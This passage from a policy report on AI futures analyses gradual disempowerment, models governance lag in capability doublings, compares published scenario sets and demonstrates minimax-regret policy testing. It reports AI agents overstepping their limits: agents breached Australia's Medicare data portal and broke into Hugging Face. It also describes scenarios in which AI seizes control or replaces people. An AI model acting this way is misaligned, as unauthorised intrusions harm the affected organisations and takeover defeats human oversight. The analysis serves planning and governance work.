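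Dependence is the stronger concern. Nobody can take back a model that American companies have already downloaded, but its developer can keep the next one private. In July, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. If China imposed them, companies that rely on Kimi or Qwen would keep their current models but fall further behind with every new release. American open-weight models of similar quality would largely solve this, and Uren favours building them.

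### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could lose influence even if AI spread widely, followed its instructions and didn't help anyone seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well now. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because all three depend on human work. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

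About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Shops sell coffee because people have wages to buy it with. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would turn towards whoever still had money, including other AI-run businesses. Competition would push firms to rely on AI, since a firm that checked every AI decision would be slower than its rivals. People would also have little reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon replace, which would speed up the change.

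Wide distribution could make this worse. A single developer might choose to slow down, but thousands of competing firms with equally good AI would find that much harder.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a small early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models were later easy to push into the same behaviour.

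The losses could be relative or absolute. Suppose people control 90 percent of spending in an economy of 100 units, and later 20 percent in an economy of 1,000. Their spending has more than doubled, from 90 units to 200, but most of the economy no longer responds to what they want. The loss becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

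Foresight's companion scenario, about AI tools with little independence, shares the profits through public funds that own AI infrastructure and pay dividends to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on such payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be temporary, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

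*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, since mass unemployment could provoke strikes, new laws or a financial crisis, any of which might slow AI down. Voters would also see wages falling while they could still remove a government. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion. The outcome may depend on how early voters act, because they will have much more to bargain with if they secure a share in the ownership of AI while employers and governments still need their work.

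## What would accelerating governance lag look like?

In a future of accelerating governance lag, legislatures and regulators fall further behind AI every year. An inspector might arrive with a checklist written for chatbots and find a company run mostly by AI agents. The company may not have broken any law, because the law may not cover what it does. Voters who want a share in the ownership of AI might struggle to get one, because they need a legislature that can act in time.

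### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term *cultural lag* in 1922. He thought that tools and machines usually change first, and that the laws, customs and beliefs that depend on them adapt later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories had injured large numbers of workers since about 1870, but most states passed laws to compensate them only from around 1910, ending a lag of about 40 years.

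David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why governments can't simply act earlier. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* finds that the EU's AI Act took too long to pass, but also that it may be premature and could commit regulators to a path that doesn't suit the way AI develops.

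Legal scholars later called the mismatch between technology and law the *pacing problem*. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland uses privacy rules as an example. Regulators describe a technology as it is at one moment, and companies then adopt practices that the wording doesn't cover. Askland argues against simply accepting the gap, because a court can't apply a principle well if it misunderstands the facts. In the foreword, Peter French warns that a growing lag would eventually turn law and ethics into an "irrelevant antique". French describes a lag that keeps growing, whereas Ogburn's could last for decades without getting worse. French offers no way to measure the lag, and without one it is hard to tell whether a lag is growing or steady.

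### Counting the gap in doublings

Suppose AI capability doubles every *d* months, and the rules in force fit the AI of *L* months ago. The rules then trail AI by:

gap = *L* / *d* doublings

If *L* is 36 months and *d* is 7 months, the gap is about 5 doublings, which makes current AI about 35 times as capable as the AI the rules were written for. If *d* falls to 4 months, the gap grows to 9 doublings, or a factor of 512. To get back to 5 doublings, lawmakers would have to cut *L* to about 21 months.

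Governance lag accelerates only if *d* falls or *L* rises. If both stay the same, the rules always trail by the same number of doublings, even when progress is fast.

Whether the lag appears to grow can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person 32 hours, while the rules fit AI that can do one-hour tasks. If both figures double, to 64 and 2, the gap is still 5 doublings, but in hours it has grown from 31 to 62. Someone who thinks the danger depends on hours would call this a growing lag. Counting in doublings is a stricter test of the archetype, because steady exponential progress isn't enough to pass it.

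*L* also rises by a month for every month a law stays unrevised. If a law takes 36 months to prepare and then stands unrevised for another 48, its *L* reaches 84 months. With *d* at 4 months, the gap grows from 9 doublings to 21. How often a legislature revises its laws can therefore matter as much as how quickly it passes them.

### Is the doubling time falling?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The last column below applies them to an *L* of 36 months.

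| Models included | Doubling time | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 doublings |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 8.4 doublings |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12.3 doublings |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

The doubling time is shorter in the later periods, as the archetype requires. But METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, which would make the gap 6.6 doublings. Most of the difference between 6.6 and 8.4 comes from a change in the test, not in AI or the law.

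The doublings may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. Leading models therefore moved through the easier range during the years when the doubling time appears to have fallen, which may explain part of the fall.

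The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler, a blogger, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the formula doesn't use them.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A doubled rate would halve *d* and double the gap. But OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

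Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle inside the company at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded at 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the task length they could handle at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months.

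Regulators may need a different *d* for each danger. A criminal who can keep retrying an attack benefits from an agent that succeeds a third of the time, but a hospital can't use such an unreliable one. The doubling time very probably fell between 2019 and 2025, but it is less clear that it kept falling in 2026.

### Is the law getting slower?

The AI Act is a good test of *L* because its history is well documented. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Parliament and the Council agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The process took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, close to the 36 in the example.

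But most of the rules applied later, and the text changed along the way. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, and the Parliament followed in June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. December 2023 is therefore a fairer starting point than April 2021, at least for those rules. The table counts from December 2023, takes its dates from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and assumes a doubling time of 131 days throughout.

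| Rules | Apply from | *L* in months | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Enforcement of those rules | August 2026 | 32 | 7.4 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | December 2027 | 48 | 11.2 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 56 | 13.0 |

The rules for high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, or nearly 4 doublings. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Even after the new dates, the rules will not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

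The EU passed the postponement fairly quickly. The Commission submitted it on 19 November 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2026), and it was in force about eight months later. The same amendment gave the EU's AI Office powers of inspection and banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission submitted the amendment. So the EU can act within about three doublings when the rule is narrow and few people oppose it.

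Delaying a rule is not always harmful. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticizes the Omnibus for postponing the requirements instead of fixing them. If Raposo is right, the delay spares companies some bad rules for 16 months, even though it widens the gap as measured by the formula.

### What the formula leaves out

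A duty to report serious accidents suits the AI of 2026 and would probably suit the AI of 2030, and laws against fraud apply whatever tool the fraudster uses. Rules with numerical thresholds become outdated much faster. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so the largest ones become ten times larger in about a year and a half. At that rate, a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones.

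The result also depends on which quantity is doubling. The think tank combines larger training runs with more efficient methods and estimates a 12- to 15-fold gain per year, which means a doubling time of a little over three months. With an *L* of 36 months, the gap is 11 or 12 doublings. But if those growth rates stay steady, the gap would be large without accelerating.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon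 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. A regulator can learn a lot about the risk of cyberattacks from the time horizon, but needs other evidence to judge the risk of bad advice to patients.

More fundamentally, the formula measures the age of rules, not their quality or whether anyone enforces them. A government could reach an *L* of zero by passing a bad law every day.

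### Why institutions fall behind

Legislation is slow partly by design, because consultation, amendments and appeals protect people from careless laws. The EU adds national and regional layers, and the Centre for Future Generations expected the AI Act to be hard to amend. But legislators have since amended parts of it in months through the Digital Omnibus.

Governments are also short of people who understand AI, which is probably one reason standards and national authorities were late. Even METR, which specializes in evaluating AI, says it skips some notable models because its capacity is limited. It also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few tasks in the set it introduced in January are hard enough for the best models. A ministry without specialists may not notice that its own tests have become too easy.

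AI companies hold much of the important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary and useful to competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR has such access only as long as the company allows it. METR takes no money from AI developers, but Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR says it would now require someone in that position to withdraw. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to report publicly on signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Until they do, a regulator might start work on a new ability only after the public sees it, and the months the ability spent inside the company would add to *L*.

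Competition between states affects both parts of the formula. When governments fear a rival, they will fund faster development, which lowers *d*, and hesitate to restrict their own companies, which raises *L*. A treaty could help, but states would need a way to check compliance. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless language model or something with military uses. The EU has the added difficulty that other countries develop most frontier AI.

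Electoral incentives can also widen the lag. Askland notes that legislators often care more about re-election than about finding the best facts and arguments. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, builds on this to explain how institutions lose the ability to recover. Visible crises take money and staff from prevention, the experts leave, and eventually nobody remains who could rebuild the lost capacity. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls too far to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These numbers come from a model rather than from observing real institutions, so they can't predict when this would happen, but the mechanism is plausible. Sahoo suggests constitutionally protecting prevention budgets to make them harder to drain in each new crisis.

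### Governance speed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Many other disclosures were also late. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

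By then, American states had begun to set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours. According to figures in the trade publication The Paypers, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of that revenue threshold. Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

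Under these laws, developers report to the state's authorities. A company could meet both deadlines without informing Australia for three months, so Australia would need its own law or an agreement with the United States.

The White House moved faster than any of the states. On 29 September 2026 it signed an accord with leading AI companies, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. All of this fits within one 131-day doubling. But the commitments are voluntary, and the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the standards are due.

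Courts can act without a new AI law. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate. But a final judgment could take years.

The fastest measures generally bind companies least. The White House obtained promises within months, California took about a year to put a disclosure bill into force, and the EU's detailed rules for high-risk systems will apply four years or more after they were agreed. Whether governance kept up in 2026 therefore depends on how binding it needs to be. If publicity, incident reports and audits are enough to make developers careful, *L* fell in the United States during these two years. If only detailed, enforceable rules are enough, the clearest evidence comes from the EU, where *L* rose by 16 months. The lag is large either way, but the case that it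 is accelerating is considerably weaker than the case that it exists.

### An end state or a process?

The Government Office for Science notes that the real future could move from one of its scenarios into another. Accelerating governance lag looks more like a temporary phase than a lasting state. The doubling time *d* can't fall forever, because it takes time to make chips, build power stations and run experiments. Once it stops falling, the gap stops widening unless *L* rises. If progress then slowed and *d* went from 4 months to 12, a gap of 9 doublings would shrink to 3 even if lawmakers acted no faster.

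Before governance catches up, the lag could also lead to concentrated control, or to a world with powerful open-weight models and weak defences. In the second case, AI would be widely distributed but would not empower people much.

A crisis could also make governments catch up. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that meaningful international cooperation may become possible only after serious incidents. Such an incident would have to be bad enough to make politicians act but mild enough to recover from, and nobody can control how severe it will be. Smaller incidents may also prompt some action. Information Age reported that Australia was planning stricter AI rules after the Medicare breach, even though the breach's direct effects were minor.

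Sahoo makes the best argument for lag as an end state. People would still vote and parliaments would still pass budgets, but AI systems would make the important decisions, and no institution would have the skill to challenge them. That outcome could be stable, but it is closer to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a lag, because institutions only lag while they are still trying to govern AI, and these would have stopped.

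A planner's main question about a passing phase is what irreversible things people will do during it, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model or replacing most of an army with machines. Ordinary rules can wait for the next revision of the law with less harm. Irreversible decisions are a good reason to write reassessment triggers into laws now, so that legislators have to revisit those laws when AI reaches a stated ability rather than after a disaster.

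## Do published sets of AI futures agree?

Concentrated control appears in most published sets of AI futures. Distributed empowerment usually appears only in part, and accelerating governance lag tends to appear as a cause of another future. For planners, this pattern is weak evidence that control of AI will concentrate, because authors choose futures to suit their readers and many rely on the same experts and data.

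### RAND and the balance of power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, presents eight scenarios for American policymakers. They vary along two axes: whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and who gains power as a result.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
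|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The two scenarios in which the United States succeeds differ mainly in whether AGI favours attackers. In Multilateral Coalition, AGI helps attack and defence about equally, so the United States and its allies can deploy it widely. In The New '90s, it finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them, and the American government takes direct control of development. Buterin's case for d/acc also depends on the balance between attack and defence, although he wants to spread power and the RAND team was studying how the United States might gain it. Because their aims differ so much, their agreement that this balance matters is stronger evidence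 than a shared scenario label would be.

Some scenarios fit their cells loosely. The AGI Coup is in the row for a single leader, but it starts with several companies racing and ends with AI systems in charge. In The Corked Bottle, a treaty restricts AGI after a serious accident, yet the United States and China both keep funding AGI.

A bigger limitation is that the second axis measures only relative power. If AGI doubled everyone's income and left the balance between countries unchanged, that future would not fit in any cell. Pavel and colleagues considered a future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but they included it in the first two columns, whereas an official in Kenya or Brazil would probably have given it a separate one.

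### The OECD and the pace of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, vary how fast AI improves:

- **Progress Stalls.** The best systems of 2030 are about as capable as those of 2025.
- **Progress Slows.** AI handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
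- **Progress Continues.** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month.
- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

Each path has a score for each of nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. Progress Stalls scores 2 or 3 on all nine, while Progress Accelerates scores 5 on seven and 4 on the two physical ones. Each path also has two variants. Some, such as Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, change the mix of abilities. The variants of Progress Accelerates are AGI, which scores 5 on all nine, and Superintelligence.

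Hobbs and colleagues consider ownership and regulation only as factors that might affect the pace of progress. They note, for example, that the concentration of computing power in a few companies could speed it up or slow it down. They don't describe who would control the resulting AI, so a ministry worried about concentrated control would learn little from the four paths.

AI has already passed the level described in Progress Stalls, the lowest path in the OECD paper. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and on this path AI in mid-2030 completes coding tasks of about four hours half the time. By 2026 the best models were so far beyond this that METR was short of tasks hard enough to measure them. The lowest path in the British set, published four months after the OECD paper, has much more capable AI.

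*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also orders its futures from less to more change, but measures change in the United States economy. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of work, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. That share gives some indication of who gains, which the OECD's nine abilities cannot.

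Scenario sets for businesses use still other axes. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) uses AI advancement and workforce readiness as its axes, which suits employers because they can train their staff but have little influence over the balance of power between countries. Snyder's Wharton School article, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026), also addresses business leaders.

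### Tegmark's outcomes and Borretti's tree

The physicist Max Tegmark looked much further ahead in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He describes twelve outcomes and compares them by asking the same questions about each, such as whether superintelligence exists and whether people are in control, safe and happy. They fall roughly into five groups:

- **People live well without a ruler.** In Libertarian utopia, property rights keep the peace between people and machines. In Egalitarian utopia, people have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income.
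- **AI rules or supervises people.** These outcomes are Benevolent dictator, Protector god, Gatekeeper and Zookeeper.
- **People confine a superintelligence and use it.** Tegmark calls this Enslaved god.
- **AI replaces people.** It does so by force in Conquerors and gently in Descendants.
- **Nobody builds superintelligence.** In 1984 a surveillance state bans the research, in Reversion people return to simpler technology, and in Self-destruction humanity dies out first.

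Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, arranges ten futures as a decision tree. Two branch off before the first question. In Misuse Doom, an AI causes a catastrophe by doing what its operator asks, and in Butlerian Jihad (the name comes from the novel *Dune*), people stop the development of superintelligence. The other eight depend on six questions:

- **Does AI reach superintelligence?** If it doesn't, Borretti asks whether it still automates almost all jobs. Yes leads to Permanent Underclass and no to Enduring Complementarity.
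- **If it does, have people solved alignment?** If they haven't, he asks how severe the consequences are. The future is Classic Doom if people die and Orion's Arm if they survive.
- **If they have, what is the AI aligned to?** An AI that follows an impersonal system of values becomes The Singleton, a single mind that rules everyone.
- **If it follows its operator's intentions, how many superintelligences are there?** One leads to The World State, a few to Power Concentration and many to MAD World.

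Borretti's tree has five questions with two answers and one with three, so it would have 96 endings if every question applied to every future. It has only eight because most questions come up on a single branch. This makes the tree easy to read but omissions hard to see. For example, the number of AI systems matters only if they are superintelligent and obey their operators, so the tree has no branch for a world where thousands of groups have capable but not superintelligent AI, which is close to distributed empowerment. A full grid would have included a cell for that world, and removing it would have required a deliberate decision.

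### Which sets contain the three archetypes?

instrumentation.co.za's *Four futures for AI* (2026) comes closest to using all three archetypes. Its two axes are who gets powerful AI and whether governance keeps pace. Euro.cz's *Co čeká svět v roce 2050* describes a set by the Boston Consulting Group with four worlds of 2050. One of them, Digital Darwinism, combines two archetypes. Weak regulation draws governments closer to large technology companies, and the richest one percent end up with half the world's wealth.

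The matches below are matters of judgement, and "partly" means that an important feature is missing.

| Set | Concentrated control | Distributed empowerment | Accelerating governance lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Authoritarian Advantage; partly The New '90s | Partly Multilateral Coalition | Partly The Wild Frontier |
| Hobbs and colleagues | None | None | A remark under Progress Accelerates |
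| Tegmark | 1984; possibly Enslaved god | Egalitarian utopia | None |
| Borretti | The World State; Power Concentration | None | None |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Take-Off; partly Transformation Economy | Partly Open Frontier | None |
| CFG | Big AI | Partly A Bright Winter | Partly Decentralised Mayhem |
| Boston Consulting Group | Digital Darwinism | Partly the AI abundance scenario | Partly Digital Darwinism |

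The New '90s is only a partial match because American courts and voters might still restrain the government that controls AGI. In Multilateral Coalition, wide use of AGI makes society more resilient, but the allies keep AGI from their rivals. In The Wild Frontier, governments can't contain the spread of AGI, though it's unclear from the scenario whether they fall further behind each year.

Scenarios with different names can also describe much the same future. In Cold War 2, the United States and China both have AGI, and the cost keeps nearly everyone else out. Pavel and colleagues classify this as decentralised development because more than one actor has AGI. On Borretti's tree, a few superintelligences that obey their operators lead to Power Concentration. Cold War 2 and Power Concentration could easily be the same world. The Wild Frontier is in the same row as Cold War 2, but on the five-point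 scale for spread of control, it would score 5 and Cold War 2 about 2.

No set in the table has governance lag as a complete future. Lag mostly helps explain how a world became chaotic or unequal, and in *Four futures for AI* it is one end of an axis. This fits the view that lag is a phase on the way to another future.

### Shared sources and fashions

Six of the seven sets in the table contain some form of concentrated control. This agreement is less impressive because several of the authors did not work independently.

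The Centre for Future Generations says it drew on earlier scenario projects by RAND, Shell and the UN's climate panel. Its background material and the OECD paper both rely on METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time, but METR's later estimates for recent models are shorter. If the older figure was too long, both sets of scenarios were wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

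The same people also contributed to several projects. The UK's AI Security Institute helped produce the British scenarios, and one of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed works there. The International AI Safety Report's writers gave input to the OECD paper, which then contributed to the report's 2026 edition, according to a notice beside OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. A planner who cites one to confirm the other would partly be counting the same evidence twice. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the economic scenarios, also outlined the three AGI timelines that Convergence Analysis describes, so those two sets of three are not independent either.

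Other similarities are probably just fashion. The British, OECD, Wharton, World Economic Forum and Korinek sets all use 2030 as their horizon, and Financial Express' *AI and 2030* observes that governments, companies and researchers increasingly plan for that date. Several sets also have four futures, the usual product of a two-by-two matrix. Authors writing at the same time also see the same news. Snyder begins with the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, which would be hard to leave out of any set written in November 2026.

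RAND's interviews are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Pavel and colleagues conducted 26, and the experts regularly brought up centralisation as an important factor, but the interviewers had probably prompted them to. They had shown the experts draft futures in which one country or alliance dominates AGI, or in which armed groups and other non-state actors use it to create anarchy. They also asked what would happen if the American government took over AI development.

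Some of the convergence seems real. Tegmark described both a surveillance state and a captive superintelligence five years before ChatGPT, so he can't have taken them from the current debate, though later authors may have taken them from him. Borretti wasn't writing for a ministry, and he still made the number of superintelligences one of his six questions. This is decent evidence that control of AI is an important uncertainty, but hardly any evidence that control will concentrate. Authors include futures they think readers should consider, and many of those are unlikely.

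### Which futures are missing?

No British scenario combines a capability score of 3 or more with a distribution score above 3. Open Frontier, the only one with a high distribution score, has a capability score of 1. The combination may be missing partly because it seemed unlikely. Financial Express reports that the British government expects a fairly small number of large technology companies to keep dominating frontier AI.

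Chance could also explain this gap. The two scales have 25 combinations, and six of them pair a capability score of 3 to 5 with a distribution score of 4 or 5. Five scenarios placed at random on different combinations would miss all six about 22 percent of the time. The officials did not choose at random, but with only five scenarios, some fairly large gaps are inevitable. Pavel and colleagues filled this one with The Wild Frontier, in which AGI is cheap and almost anyone can get it. But they were looking for high-impact futures rather than probable ones, so its inclusion isn't evidence that the combination is likely.

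CFG left out benign open-weight futures because it considered them less relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. British officials left largely benign futures out of their 2023 set for a similar reason.

The draft scenarios that RAND showed its interviewees included a benign future, The New Renaissance, in which people keep AGI under control and science flourishes. It is missing from the final eight. Pavel and colleagues don't explain why, but a change of axis could account for it. They sorted the drafts by whether governance succeeded, and the final set by who gains power. Scientific progress still appears in the two scenarios where the United States succeeds, but there it counts as an advantage over rivals.

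The interests of policy readers therefore seem to explain more of these gaps than likelihood does. Each choice is defensible, because a security official has more use for a list of dangers than for one of unexpected benefits. But a planner who reads several sets to get a balanced view will find the same kind of future missing from most of them. Good outcomes from widely shared AI are easier to find in work by people without a government audience, such as Tegmark's Egalitarian utopia and the Foresight Institute's d/acc pathway. A ministry considering restrictions on open-weight models should read at least one source of that kind. Otherwise it will see many possible downsides of openness but very few of restrictions.

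### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the wider debate also has a gap. They sort opinions on a two-by-two chart, with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and the other for how seriously they take bottlenecks, the slow human and organisational changes needed before AI has much effect.

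Technological determinism is the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues attribute it to many AI chief executives, who predict a century of progress within a few years. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes the opposing camp as people who treat institutions as fixed and try to slow the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be transformative, but they think institutions will determine the pace of change and need serious reform.

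Neely gives an example from Kapoor and colleagues, in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A determinist could expect AI to make the delay irrelevant, and a sceptic could cite the delay as proof that AI changes little. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether trials could be redesigned to get drugs to patients sooner.

The chart shows opinions, but the position missing from it suggests a future that published sets also rarely include. In that future, AI is extremely capable, but its effects arrive slowly because hospitals, courts and companies take years to change. The British set has no such scenario. Hobbs and colleagues mention in one sentence that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption, but they don't develop the idea into a scenario.

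Determinists can reasonably reply that if AI becomes good enough to design trials, draft regulations and run companies, it may help remove the bottlenecks, and this future might last only a few years. Neely separately objects that organisations which redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. Kapoor and colleagues also have a stake in the argument, because they made it while announcing a new research organisation that will study these bottlenecks.

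Even a few years would matter to a government. A finance ministry that planned only for Take-Off might set aside money for mass unemployment in 2030, when the government more urgently needed people to redesign clinical trials, court procedures and benefit systems. Adding a scenario that scores 5 on capability and 2 on adoption would be an easy way to notice this need.

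## How do planners use archetypes to choose policies?

In the guidance that accompanies its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for deciding what to do. In *stress testing*, officials check how a policy would perform in each scenario. In *backcasting*, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. They can also add a sudden *shock* to a scenario and see whether their plan would still work.

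### Stress testing

Officials stress-test a proposed policy against each scenario. They ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. By the end, they should have a strategy with clear assumptions and know how to adapt it.

The British scenarios are deliberately general, so a department has to adapt them before using them. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed advanced AI in every scenario and reinterpreted the other axes. Global cooperation, for example, became partly a question of whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. The department then looked at the same subjects in each scenario, including staff, patients and equity, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check that the results were credible. Assuming advanced AI kept the exercise manageable, but the department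 can't use the results to identify which plans would waste money if AI progress slowed.

A small example shows how a stress test can help a government choose between policies. Suppose it is considering three:

- **Central licensing.** Only companies with a licence may develop or run the most capable AI.
- **Broad access with defensive technology.** The government supports open models and pays for protection against their misuse.
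- **Faster institutions.** The government hires technical staff and shortens the time it takes to revise rules.

The payoffs below run from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). They are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Policy | Concentrated control | Distributed empowerment | Accelerating governance lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central licensing | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Broad access with defensive technology | 7 | 8 | 2 |
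| Faster institutions | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Central licensing scores only 3 under concentrated control because licences could protect the dominant developers from new competitors. Broad access scores 2 under governance lag because dangerous models might spread before anyone had defences ready.

A policy's *regret* in a given future is how far it falls short of the best available policy in that future. Under concentrated control, broad access scores highest, with 7, and central licensing scores 3, so central licensing has a regret of 7 − 3 = 4.

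| Policy | Concentrated control | Distributed empowerment | Accelerating governance lag | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central licensing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad access with defensive technology | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster institutions | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose faster institutions. This policy is the best choice in only one future, but in every other future it scores within 2 points of the best policy for that future. The planner's rule, known as *minimax regret*, doesn't depend on how likely each future is.

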